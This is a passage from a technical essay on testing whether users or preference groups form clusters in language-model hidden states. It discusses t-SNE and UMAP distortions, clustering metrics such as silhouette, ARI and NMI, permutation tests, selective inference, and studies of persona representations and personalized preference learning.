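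That proof did not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot. Arora and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the cluster centres stay apart. Their theorem requires the squared distances within each cluster to be nearly equal, at some value *b*. The squared distances between two clusters must be at least 1 + *γ* log *n* times the larger of their *b* values, where *n* is the number of points and *γ* measures how much the distances within clusters vary. For Gaussian clusters in *d* dimensions, it is enough for the centres to be about *d*^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cluster has a radius of about *d*^(1/2). With 4,096 coordinates, the separation is 8 and the radius is 64. t-SNE can therefore reveal clusters whose centres are much closer together than the clusters are wide.

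Both theorems show that clusters in the data appear as clusters on the plot, but a reader has to infer the data's structure from the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how limited that inference is. Their argument rests on the fact that adding the same constant *A* to every squared distance leaves the affinities *p*(*j*|*i*) unchanged, because the numerator and every term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, exp(−*A*/2*σᵢ*²), which cancels. The plot therefore stays the same too.

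Suppose users fall into two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between users in the same group and 4 between users in different groups. Users in different groups are then twice as far apart as users in the same group. If we add one coordinate for each user, equal to √48 for that user and 0 for everyone else, every squared distance grows by 48 + 48 = 96, to 97 within groups and 100 between them. The distances are now 9.85 and 10, a difference of only 1.5 percent, but t-SNE produces exactly the same two clusters.

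Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any dataset with clusters, there is another dataset with arbitrarily little separation and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP plots of the two datasets also looked alike, apart from the positions of the clusters. Reducing the data with PCA first, as is common, breaks the exact equivalence. But in their tests on two artificial clouds of points, datasets with very different separation still gave similar plots.

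The two lines of theory are compatible. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster through affinities, and the impostor has the same affinities as the original, so it counts as clustered in their sense. The impostor also preserves the order of all distances, so each point's nearest neighbours are the same. The plot exaggerates the differences between distances, but even a small difference can be informative. In the example with private coordinates, the direction that separates the two groups is unchanged, so a classifier could still use it to sort every user correctly. Bergam and colleagues mention that ignoring a constant may help filter out high-dimensional noise.

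Their result for points that are nearly all the same distance apart is more worrying. They took 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by at most about 1 percent. Different changes led t-SNE to produce strikingly different plots, and they prove that changes this small can yield any plot t-SNE is able to produce. They chose the changes deliberately, and ordinary noise would rarely resemble them. But many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances between points, so a small change in how a researcher prepares the hidden states could alter the plot considerably.

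Adding a single point can also erase clusters from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most of the points than they are to one another, so it becomes nearly every point's nearest neighbour and takes up much of their affinity. Adding an "average user" to a t-SNE plot for reference would introduce the same kind of point. In the experiment, the extra point barely changed the PCA plot, and it changed the UMAP plot less than the t-SNE plot.

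t-SNE can also hide genuine outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, no converged t-SNE layout can separate one point from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1), however extreme the point is in the data. In practice, the margin rarely exceeded 0.2 times the diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other records. A t-SNE plot might well have hidden the missing abstracts that stood out in Liu and colleagues' data.

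### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells have debated these plots extensively and quantified the distortion. Their data resemble hidden states in form, since each point has thousands of coordinates and researchers colour the points by label afterwards.

Chari and Pachter compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the plot, using Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 cells, so the plots kept fewer than half of the true neighbours. The ranking of cell types by their distance from one another correlated at 0.4 or less with the ranking in the full data. Within groups of cells that were about equally far apart in the full data, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance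 grew between 4-fold and 200-fold on the plots.

To illustrate this, they trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours on the plot belonged to the same cell type. This was above 90 percent for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62 percent for PCA and the elephant. They also measured what share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full data were still among its ten nearest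 on the plot. This share was above 15 but under 40 percent for t-SNE and UMAP, and below 5 percent for PCA and the elephant.

The cell-type labels came from clustering, which could have biased the comparison towards methods that show clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated data with known types and got the same result.

Lause and colleagues agree with Chari and Pachter that the plots distort distances, that they shouldn't be used for further calculation, and that any finding should be checked in the full data. Their remaining factual disagreement is about how well a cell's neighbours on the plot predict its label. Chari and Pachter found that these neighbours did consistently worse than neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data, whereas Lause and colleagues found that they did as well or better. The difference may be due to the two teams using partly different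 datasets and different numbers of neighbours. de Bodt and colleagues take a similar position to Lause and colleagues, that plots are for generating hypotheses which other methods should then test. Kobak is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent support.

Based on these measurements, plots of users are better evidence for claims about groups than about individuals. If the colours on a t-SNE plot are well separated, users with the same label probably do tend to be near one another in the hidden-state space. But the plot is weak evidence that Kemal is the user most like Tom, because that depends on exact neighbours, and the plots got most of those wrong.

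Chari and Pachter also describe a circularity that studies of users can easily repeat. Common software builds one neighbour graph and uses it for both clustering and UMAP. If a researcher clusters users this way and then colours the UMAP plot by cluster, the colours will form neatly separated groups because both results come from the same graph.

### Projections that use the labels

The three methods so far ignore the group labels. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction that separates the labelled groups best. It chooses *w* to maximize

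*J*(*w*) = *w*ᵀ*S*_B*w* / *w*ᵀ*S*_W*w*

where *S*_B measures the spread between group averages and *S*_W the spread within groups. The resulting plot is often much cleaner than one from PCA. With more coordinates than users, however, it will be clean whatever the labels are.

Even randomly labelled users can be separated perfectly. If 200 users each have 4,096 coordinates and a coin toss labels each user +1 or −1, a direction *w* that makes *xᵢ*ᵀ*w* equal the label of every user *i* only has to satisfy 200 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. Such a direction exists for every possible labelling as long as no user's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Along it, all the +1 users fall on one point and all the −1 users on another.

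If the coordinates are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the shortest such *w* has a length of about √(200/3,895), or 0.23. New users then form a single cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, and their coin-toss labels are evenly mixed within it.

Running PCA first reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. On average, *p* coordinates explain *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variance in random labels for *n* users. The table shows roughly how many of the 200 users this puts on the correct side of the dividing line.

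| Coordinates kept | Users in the fit | New users |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 percent | 50 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 50 percent |
| 100 | 84 percent | 50 percent |
| 150 | 96 percent | 50 percent |
| 199 or more | 100 percent | 50 percent |

The remedy is to fit the projection on one set of users and plot a different set. As with probes, holding out new messages from the same users is not enough.

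PCA and linear discriminant analysis work well for plotting held-out users because both give a fixed formula for placing new points. Standard t-SNE has no such formula. UMAP can add new points to an existing layout, but when Chari and Pachter added evenly spread random points, the points took on a structure like that of the cells used to build the layout. Held-out users who fall neatly into the clusters of a UMAP plot are therefore weak evidence. Supervised UMAP takes labels as input, so it warrants the same suspicion as discriminant analysis. In Chari and Pachter's tests, even supervised UMAP predicted cell labels less well than the higher-dimensional data did.

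### Removing a known factor before plotting

Often the clusters on a plot are real but already familiar. If users asked about different topics, t-SNE will probably group them by topic, and any grouping by preference will be hard to see. *Conditional t-SNE*, which Kang, García García and colleagues (2019) proposed in a paper of the same name, takes the known labels as input and discounts them. It leaves the affinities *pᵢⱼ* in the data alone and changes the ones on the plot:

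*rᵢⱼ* = *α*′*qᵢⱼ* / *O* if *i* and *j* have the same label

*rᵢⱼ* = *β*′*qᵢⱼ* / *O* if they do not

*O* makes the values add up to 1, and *α*′ is larger than *β*′. The program then minimizes KL(*P*‖*R*) instead of KL(*P*‖*Q*). With two equally common topics and *β*′ = 0.01, the value Kang and colleagues suggest, *α*′ is about 1.99. A pair with the same topic then counts 199 times as much as a pair with different topics at the same distance on the plot. Two users who are close in the data because they share a topic no longer have to be plotted close together, since the shared label already accounts for their closeness, and the layout can show other similarities.

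Kang and colleagues tested conditional t-SNE on 1,000 artificial points with ten coordinates. The first four coordinates divided the points into five clusters, the next two independently divided the same points into four, and the rest were noise. Ordinary t-SNE showed the five clusters. When they supplied those five clusters as known labels, conditional t-SNE showed the other four. When they supplied both sets of labels, only noise remained.

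Kang and colleagues also applied it to 500,000 American Facebook users, each represented by an embedding of 128 numbers computed from the pages and groups they followed. On the ordinary plot, most clusters matched geographical regions. When region was used as the known label, a cluster of people interested in horse riding appeared, whose members had been scattered across the ordinary plot. A cluster of people interested in Indian culture was visible on both plots. Kang and colleagues judged the plots by inspection because there was no correct grouping to compare them with. The embeddings were not hidden states of a language model, but the way region hid shared interests is similar to how topic could hide preference.

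Conditional t-SNE has no equally neat counterpart for UMAP. Kang and colleagues suggest strengthening the repulsion between users who share a label and weakening it between others, but this loses the probabilistic meaning and requires tuning two constants instead of one. A conditional t-SNE plot is still a t-SNE plot, so its cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters remain unreliable.

Discounting the topic can also discount the preference when the two coincide. If everyone who wants a worked calculation asks about paint and everyone who wants a bare number asks about medicine, the groups would vanish from the plot whether the model had represented the preference or only the topic.

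## How can clustering be measured instead of judged by eye?

To test a claim that users form clusters, a researcher can check whether the points form clusters at all, which requires no labels, and whether the clusters match groups known in advance, such as users who want short answers. The two answers can differ, because hidden states may form clear clusters by topic that have nothing to do with preference. Two preference groups may also differ on average while all their points form one continuous cloud.

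Both questions are about the hidden-state space, so the calculations should use the full vectors rather than positions on a plot. In the earlier example with private coordinates, two datasets with very different separation produced the same t-SNE plot, so any score computed from the plot would be the same for both.

### Do the points form clusters?

The most common clustering method is *k-means*. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres:

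*W*ₖ = Σᵣ Σ_(*i* in cluster *r*) ‖*xᵢ* − *cᵣ*‖²

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, warns that k-means returns *k* clusters whatever the data. Given a single bell-shaped cloud in one dimension and *k* = 2, it cuts the cloud down the middle. The two centres are 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the cut, and *W* falls by 64 percent even though the data has no gap.

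*W*ₖ also tends to fall as *k* rises, so a low value is not evidence for a particular number of clusters. Many researchers plot *W*ₖ against *k* and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, a rule that Tibshirani and Walther (2005) attribute to statistical folklore. Schubert wants reviewers to reject conclusions based on this rule.

The *silhouette score*, from Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, compares each point's own cluster with the nearest other one:

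*s*(*i*) = (*b*(*i*) − *a*(*i*)) / max(*a*(*i*), *b*(*i*))

Here *a*(*i*) is the average distance from user *i* to the other members of the same cluster, and *b*(*i*) is the average distance to the members of the closest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the user lies between two clusters. For the two datasets with the same t-SNE plot, the silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in one and (10 − 9.85)/10 = 0.015 in the other.

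A high average silhouette doesn't require a gap between clusters. Suppose users are spread evenly along a line, from those who like very short answers to those who like very long ones. If k-means cuts the line in half, the average silhouette is about 0.63, even though neighbours on opposite sides of the cut are as alike as any other neighbours.

The silhouette is also undefined for a single cluster, so a researcher who uses it to choose *k* will always find at least two. *Personalized Benchmarking* used this procedure and found three clusters of writing style among the 115 Chatbot Arena users, but the procedure could not have shown if the users instead formed one continuous cloud. The researchers correctly clustered the full 768-dimensional style vectors. The PCA plot of the three clusters covers about 30 percent of the variance.

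A low silhouette score is weak evidence against the existence of separate groups, at least in thousands of dimensions. If two groups have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates and their centres are 10 apart, distances average about 90.5 within a group and 91.1 between groups, so the silhouette is only 0.006. Yet a boundary halfway between the centres would put practically every user on the correct side.

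The *gap statistic* can return a single cluster. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare *W*ₖ with its value in reference data that have no clusters:

Gap(*k*) = E\*[log *W*ₖ] − log *W*ₖ

E\* is the average over many reference datasets, usually drawn uniformly at random from a box that covers the range of the real data. The usual rule is to take the smallest *k* whose gap is at least the gap for *k* + 1 minus one standard error.

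Splitting reference points spread evenly along a line into two clusters reduces *W* to a quarter of its value, so log *W* falls by 1.39. Splitting one bell-shaped cloud lowers log *W* by only 1.01, so the gap shrinks by about 0.37 from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2, and the rule selects one cluster. For two bell-shaped clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres 10 apart, log *W* falls by 3.26, so the gap grows by 1.87 and the rule rejects a single cluster.

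The shape of the reference box matters for hidden states because a few directions can hold most of the variance. Suppose users are spread evenly along a diagonal through 100 coordinates. Cutting this line in half reduces *W* to a quarter, but cutting in half a set of points spread evenly through a box in all 100 coordinates reduces *W* by less than 1 percent. The gap therefore rises by about 1.38 from one cluster to two, which is a false sign of clusters. Tibshirani and colleagues also propose a box aligned with the principal components. Here that box would be long and thin, which would remove the false signal.

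### Do the clusters match known groups?

The *adjusted Rand index* measures how closely two ways of grouping the same users agree. Suppose k-means has sorted 12 users into two clusters, and each user's choices show which kind of answer they prefer.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Worked answer | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The index works with pairs of users, which avoids having to decide which cluster corresponds to which preference. A set of *n* users contains C(*n*, 2) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With *nᵢⱼ* for the cells of the table, *aᵢ* for the row totals, *bⱼ* for the column totals and *N* for the number of users:

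ARI = (*S* − *E*) / (*M* − *E*)

*S* = Σ C(*nᵢⱼ*, 2)

*E* = Σ C(*aᵢ*, 2) × Σ C(*bⱼ*, 2) / C(*N*, 2)

*M* = ½ [Σ C(*aᵢ*, 2) + Σ C(*bⱼ*, 2)]

*S* is the number of pairs of users that share both a cluster and a preference. Each cell with five users contains ten pairs and each cell with one user contains none, so *S* = 20. Each row and each column has six users, who form 15 pairs, so the row sum and the column sum are both 30. With 66 pairs in all, the number of matching pairs expected by chance is *E* = 30 × 30 / 66 = 13.64. The number for a perfect match is *M* = 30.

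ARI = (20 − 13.64) / (30 − 13.64) = 0.39

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when the clusters match the preference groups perfectly and averages 0 for random groupings. Ten of the 12 users are in the cluster that fits their preference, but the index is only 0.39 because a random grouping would also group many pairs of users correctly.

The plain Rand index lacks this correction. It is the share of pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both, which here is 46/66 = 0.70. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example with 29 items and a table filled in at random. The plain index was 0.677, which looks like good agreement, but the adjusted index was −0.014.

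A clustering can have a high adjusted index and still completely fail to separate small groups. Suppose 80 users want short answers, ten want worked calculations and ten want diagrams, and the clustering finds the 80 but merges the other two groups. The index is 0.95, because nearly all the pairs of users who share a preference come from the large group. Papers should therefore report the table of counts alongside the index.

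The correction also depends on what counts as a random grouping. *Comparing partitions* (Hubert and Arabie, 1985) introduced the version above, which shuffles users among clusters of fixed sizes. Gates and Ahn (2017) point out in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* that k-means fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes. They derived alternative baselines and found that the choice of baseline can change which of several clusterings appears to match best.

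*Normalized mutual information* asks how much a user's cluster reveals about their group. With *C* for the cluster, *G* for the group and *H* for entropy:

I(*C*; *G*) = Σ *p*(*c*, *g*) log [*p*(*c*, *g*) / (*p*(*c*) *p*(*g*))]

NMI = 2 I(*C*; *G*) / (*H*(*C*) + *H*(*G*))

In the table of 12 users, both entropies are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0.35 bits, so NMI is 0.35. If each user is instead placed in a separate cluster, knowing the cluster is enough to know the user's preference, so the mutual information rises to its maximum of 1 bit. The entropy of the clusters is log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, and NMI is 2/4.58 = 0.44. This clustering is useless and has an adjusted Rand index of 0, yet its NMI is higher than that of the clustering that sorted ten of the 12 users correctly.

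*Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) uses the same extreme case to show that the measure favours too many clusters. Random labels also score above zero on average, because mutual information can't be negative. In the paper's tests on artificial networks, the conventional measure favoured algorithms that found too many communities. The paper recommends a version that also counts the information needed to describe the table itself and divides by the entropy of the known groups alone. When the known groups are equal in size, this version gives 0 if every user has their own cluster.

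This bias is a practical problem when the points are conversations, because they may well cluster by individual user. Suppose 12 users have 50 conversations each, and each user's conversations form a separate cluster. NMI is then 0.44 for any label that divides the users six and six, even a random one. The adjusted Rand index is 0.16 rather than 0, because it corrects for chance as if labels were shuffled among the 600 conversations individually, when all of a user's conversations share the same preference label.

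### Why the number of users sets the strength of the evidence

Fifty conversations with Ruth provide little evidence about other people who want short answers. All 50 share her phrasing, interests and message length, so they aren't independent samples of her preference group.

The earlier calculation of averages had group centres at 0 and 2 and a variance of 16 between conversations, and it assumed that everyone in a group had the same centre. Real users differ, so suppose that each user's own centre varies around the group's with a variance of 4. With *n* users per group and *m* conversations per user:

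variance of a group's mean = 4/*n* + 16/(*nm*)

For three users with 50 conversations each, this is 1.33 + 0.11 = 1.44. Collecting 500 conversations per user reduces it only to 1.34. Spreading the original 150 conversations over 15 users, ten each, reduces it to 0.37.

With three users per group, the difference between the group means has a standard error of 1.70, so a difference of 2 could easily arise by chance. A researcher who treated all 300 conversations as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.52 and report a difference of almost four standard errors.

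A *permutation test* can account for this without assuming a bell curve. The researcher computes a measure of group difference, such as the distance between the group centres. They then reassign the preference labels among the users in every possible way, keeping all of a user's conversations under the same label, and recompute the measure each time. The *p*-value is the share of these assignments, including the true one, that give a difference at least as large as the true assignment does.

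Six users can form two groups of three in only ten ways. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to choose which three get the label "short answer", but swapping the two labels leaves the distance unchanged, so each split is counted twice. Even if the true split gives the largest distance, the *p*-value is 1/10, and more conversations from the same six users cannot lower it.

| Users, in two equal groups | Possible splits | Smallest *p*-value |
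|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 35 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 92,378 | 0.00001 |

Shuffling the labels of the 300 conversations individually would allow about 10⁸⁹ arrangements and could produce a tiny *p*-value. But this tests only the hypothesis that conversations are unrelated to their labels. If each user's conversations resemble one another, almost any assignment of labels to the six users would give a significant result.

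Researchers running a permutation test should redo every choice that depended on the labels each time they shuffle the labels. For example, if they originally picked the layer with the largest group difference, they should pick whichever layer has the largest difference after each shuffle.

### Individual users or shared groups?

Even with many users, a researcher has to find out whether the hidden states reflect something that a group shares or only who is writing. A split of the variance into three parts helps. Write *x* for the hidden state of one conversation, *x̄ᵤ* for the average of that user's conversations, *x̄*_g for the average of the user's group and *x̄* for the overall average. If groups are the same size and users have equally many conversations, then, summing over all conversations:

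Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖² = Σ‖*x̄*_g − *x̄*‖² + Σ‖*x̄ᵤ* − *x̄*_g‖² + Σ‖*x* − *x̄ᵤ*‖²

The terms on the right measure variation between groups, between users within a group, and within each user. For example, six users could be measured along one coordinate, each with a variance of 0.04 between conversations. In one model, users who want short answers have averages of 1, 2 and 3, and users who want worked answers have averages of 7, 8 and 9. In another, the averages are 0, 4 and 8 for short answers and 2, 6 and 10 for worked ones.

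| Model | Between groups | Between users within a group | Within users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9 | 9.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Averages of 0, 4, 8 and 2, 6, 10 | 1.00 | 10.67 | 0.04 |

The conversations form six tight clumps in both models, so a plot coloured by user would look convincing for either one. But users with the same preference lie near one another only in the first model.

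The between-group part is rarely zero, even for meaningless labels. Randomly assigned labels are expected to account for 1/(*n* − 1) of the variance among *n* users' averages, or 20 percent for six users. The true labels account for 93 percent in the first model and 9 percent in the second. In the permutation test, the true split separates the users best of the ten splits in the first model, so *p* = 0.1. In the second, seven of the ten splits separate the users at least as well as the true one, so *p* = 0.7. Even an almost perfect pattern in six users is therefore weak evidence that the pattern would hold for others.

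Another check uses people and topics left out of the analysis. The researcher computes the centre of each preference group from some users' conversations about, say, home repairs, then assigns each remaining user to the nearest centre and compares the result with that user's known preference. If this works for new conversations from the same people but fails for new people, the hidden states probably reflected individuals. If it works for new people asking about home repairs but fails when they ask about medicines, the difference between groups depends on the topic. Leaving out both users and topics tests both kinds of generalization at once, although people's preferences may change with the topic, as Ruth's do.

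Held-out users must not influence any decision, including the choice of prediction model. *Personalized Benchmarking* held out 18 of its 115 users and predicted their ratings of 20 language models from their topics and writing style. The average error was 0.450 under both rating systems, compared with 0.688 and 0.510 when the average user's ratings were used as the prediction for everyone. But the researchers also chose the design of their prediction networks to minimize error on the same 18 users, so the reported gains are probably overstated. Eighteen users is also a small test set.

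### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Researchers without preference labels sometimes try to confirm their clusters by testing whether the clusters' averages differ. The averages almost always differ, because the algorithm forms clusters by separating dissimilar points. If k-means splits 100 points from one bell-shaped cloud with a standard deviation of 1 into two halves, the halves' averages differ by about 1.6. In an ordinary test, the standard error is 0.2, so the difference is eight standard errors and the *p*-value is about 10⁻¹⁵, even though the data contain no groups. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about such "double dipping", using the same data to choose a question and to answer it, back to the 1940s.

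Splitting the data doesn't necessarily help. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated data without clusters and split it in two. They clustered one part, assigned the points in the other part to the resulting clusters, and tested only those points. The *p*-values were still far too small, because the points were assigned to clusters by their positions and the test then compared those same positions. The check on new users in the previous section avoids this problem because the users' preference labels come from their choices, not from their hidden states.

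Gao and colleagues' solution is to ask how surprising the distance between two clusters is, given that the algorithm found those clusters. Their method slides the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, leaves everything else in place, and works out at which distances the algorithm would still return the same two clusters. With *S* for this set of distances and *d* for the observed distance, the corrected *p*-value is

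*p* = P(*φ* ≥ *d* | *φ* ∈ *S*), where *φ* ~ *σ*√(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*) · χ_q

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the cluster sizes, *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *q* is the number of coordinates, and χ_q is the length of a vector of *q* independent standard normal values, so *φ* is the distance that noise alone would produce. In one of the paper's examples, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The ordinary test calculates the probability that noise would produce a distance of at least 4. The corrected test calculates that probability given that the distance is already at least 2.8, which makes it much higher.

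The method was tested on 600 blood cells of a single type, which hierarchical clustering had divided into three clusters. For every pair of clusters, the ordinary *p*-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the corrected *p*-values were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. In a sample with three real cell types, all the corrected *p*-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

The corrected test can also miss real differences. When penguins were clustered by bill and flipper length, it gave *p*-values of 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters that looked well separated and contained different species. The test had little power here because the distance between the clusters in each pair was close to the smallest at which the algorithm would have found the same clusters.

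The original method suits hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging the closest ones. Chen and Witten extended it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) extends it to k-means clusters in a neural network's internal features and gives the details for piecewise-linear networks. Transformers aren't piecewise linear, but a researcher can treat their hidden states as the data and apply Chen and Witten's test directly.

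Gao and colleagues' test assumes independent observations and normally distributed noise of known size. Several conversations from one user are not independent, so they should be averaged into one point per user. Estimating the noise is harder, because a study of users may have a few hundred people and 4,096 coordinates. For the single-type blood cells, Gao and colleagues could estimate it from 9,303 further cells of the same type, with only 500 coordinates.

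A small corrected *p*-value also doesn't establish a gap between the clusters. Each user can have their own true position under the test, which checks only whether the average positions of two clusters differ. If users range evenly from those who like short answers to those who like long ones, the two halves of that range have different averages, and with enough data the test will correctly detect the difference. The gap statistic more directly addresses whether the users form two groups or one continuum.

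## Where have users or preference groups been reported to cluster?

Researchers have reported clusters in both hidden states and user embeddings. In the main study of hidden states, researchers gave models statements about personality, ethics and politics, none of them written by users. The user embeddings represent individual users, some real and some simulated, but the training that produces them can itself separate users or group them together.

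### Hidden states of persona statements

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for where language models encode *personas*, meaning sets of traits, values and beliefs. They used 14 datasets: five on personality traits such as extraversion, five on ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and four on political views such as conservatism. Each dataset has 300 statements that fit the persona and 300 that do not. For extraversion, "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" fits and "I am quiet and don't socialize much" does not. A language model wrote the statements and labels, and Cintas and colleagues kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.85.

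One study ran statements that fit or did not fit a persona through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each of which has 32 layers, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each persona, it applied PCA to both sets of statements together and coloured the points by label. On the anti-immigration plot, the two colours overlap considerably in the initial layer and separate most clearly in the last layer of Llama-3.

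They also measured how clearly the groups separated, using 100 statements of each kind. The table shows Llama-3's results for the five personality traits, with layer 1 on the left of each arrow and layer 31, the last layer, on the right. For two groups, the Davies-Bouldin score is the sum of their average spreads divided by the distance between their centres, so a lower value means clearer separation.

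| Trait | Silhouette | Distance between centres | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.500 → 0.792 | 0.403 → 27.57 | 0.731 → 0.326 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.635 → 0.813 | 0.370 → 27.47 | 0.569 → 0.285 |
| Openness | 0.602 → 0.795 | 0.414 → 27.60 | 0.645 → 0.319 |
| Extraversion | 0.578 → 0.788 | 0.382 → 27.47 | 0.705 → 0.330 |
| Neuroticism | 0.584 → 0.796 | 0.378 → 27.22 | 0.686 → 0.306 |

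Cintas and colleagues conclude that personas show large differences only in the final third of the layers. In all three models, the group centres were farthest apart in layers 20 to 31. But distances are hard to compare across layers, because hidden states usually grow as each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In the table, the distance between centres grows about 70-fold while the Davies-Bouldin score only halves, so the spread within the groups must have grown roughly 30-fold. Relative to that spread, the groups are about twice as far apart at the last layer as at layer 1. The silhouette, which also ignores overall scale, was already between 0.50 and 0.64 at layer 1, so for these five traits the groups are separated almost from the start and the late layers increase the separation.

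The silhouettes are also high partly because they were computed on the principal components, which covered 66 to 90 percent of the variance, rather than on all 4,096 coordinates. The earlier example had two groups with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and centres 10 apart, and its silhouette was 0.006 in the full space. Along the line joining the two centres, the same data have a silhouette of about 0.89, because distances average 1.1 within a group and 10 between groups. A silhouette of 0.8 on principal components therefore can't be compared with one from full hidden states.

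A second analysis used a method called Deep Scan to search for individual coordinates in the last layer of Llama-3 that distinguish personas. For each coordinate of a test statement, Deep Scan computes the share of reference statements with a higher value. It then searches for a set of statements and a set of coordinates where these shares differ most from those expected for reference statements, alternately improving one set while holding the other fixed. Because the method uses ranks, a few coordinates with huge values cannot dominate the result.

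The table shows how well the selected statements matched the target at three levels of difficulty. Precision is the share of selected statements that belong to the target, and recall is the share of the target's statements that the method selected.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that fit a persona against those that do not | 0.77 to 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| One persona against others in the same topic | 0.42 to 0.97 | 0.50 to 0.98 |
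| One topic against the other two | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.95 |

The results were weakest for telling personas apart within a topic, which is the task closest to telling groups of users apart. Nine of the 14 personas had a precision of 0.63 or less. For agreeableness it was 0.42, so more than half the statements the method picked out as agreeable came from other personality datasets. Some of those may well have been agreeable too, since a label for one persona doesn't rule out another. Whole topics were easy to tell apart, as one would expect if subject matter affects the hidden state more than the speaker's position on it does.

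Cintas and colleagues then counted how many of the selected coordinates different personas shared. All five ethical theories shared 719 of the 4,096 coordinates (17.6 percent), with 15 to 57 unique to each theory. The five personality traits shared 312 (7.6 percent), with 62 to 209 unique to each. The four political views shared 386 (9.4 percent), with 84 to 227 unique to each. They conclude that models represent political views in more distinct places than ethical ones.

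The number of shared coordinates depends heavily on the sizes of the sets. Five random sets that each contained 70 percent of the coordinates would share about 17 percent by chance, and five sets of 60 percent would share about 8 percent. The political result is also ambiguous. The largest overlap among the political personas was between conservative and liberal statements, so many of the coordinates they share probably respond to politics as a subject rather than to either side.

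No users took part in this study. Each point represents a single sentence, often one that states the trait openly, so the results show that hidden states differ between sentences that express a trait and sentences that don't. They don't show whether a model would infer a trait from Ruth's question about paint. Cintas and colleagues acknowledge that model-written text may be less varied than human text, and they describe their findings as correlations that would need to be confirmed by editing the hidden states. PerFit used real people's histories, but without preference labels. Neither study plotted hidden states from many users' ordinary conversations and coloured them by what those users chose.

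### User embeddings and the training that arranges them

Groups can enter a user embedding by assumption. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) introduced P-RLHF, which trains a language model on people's choices between answers together with a record of who made each choice. In its cluster-based version, the embedding of user *u* is a weighted sum of *K* vectors that all users share:

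*e*ᵤ = Σₖ *w*ᵤₖ*v*ₖ

The researcher sets the number of groups, *K*, before training, so it is not a finding. Users can also mix the shared vectors in different proportions, so they might not form separate clusters even in this model.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one network to turn a few of a user's past choices into a vector and a second network to predict from that vector which answers the user will prefer. In their plots, simulated users with different preferences appeared in different regions. Because the input includes the users' choices, such a plot is more closely tied to preference than a plot of prompts would be. But the researchers had defined the simulated groups themselves, so the plots could show only that the method recovered groups already in the data.

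Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PROPER*, left it to training to decide who belongs together. PROPER adapts Llama-2-7B in three stages: to all users, then to groups, then to individuals. In the group stage, several adapters called experts stand for user groups, and a router decides how much each expert contributes to an answer. The router bases these weights on the text and on a user embedding that starts out random and changes during training. An additional training term penalizes users for having similar weights. With *ωᵢ* for the weights of user *i*, the penalty is

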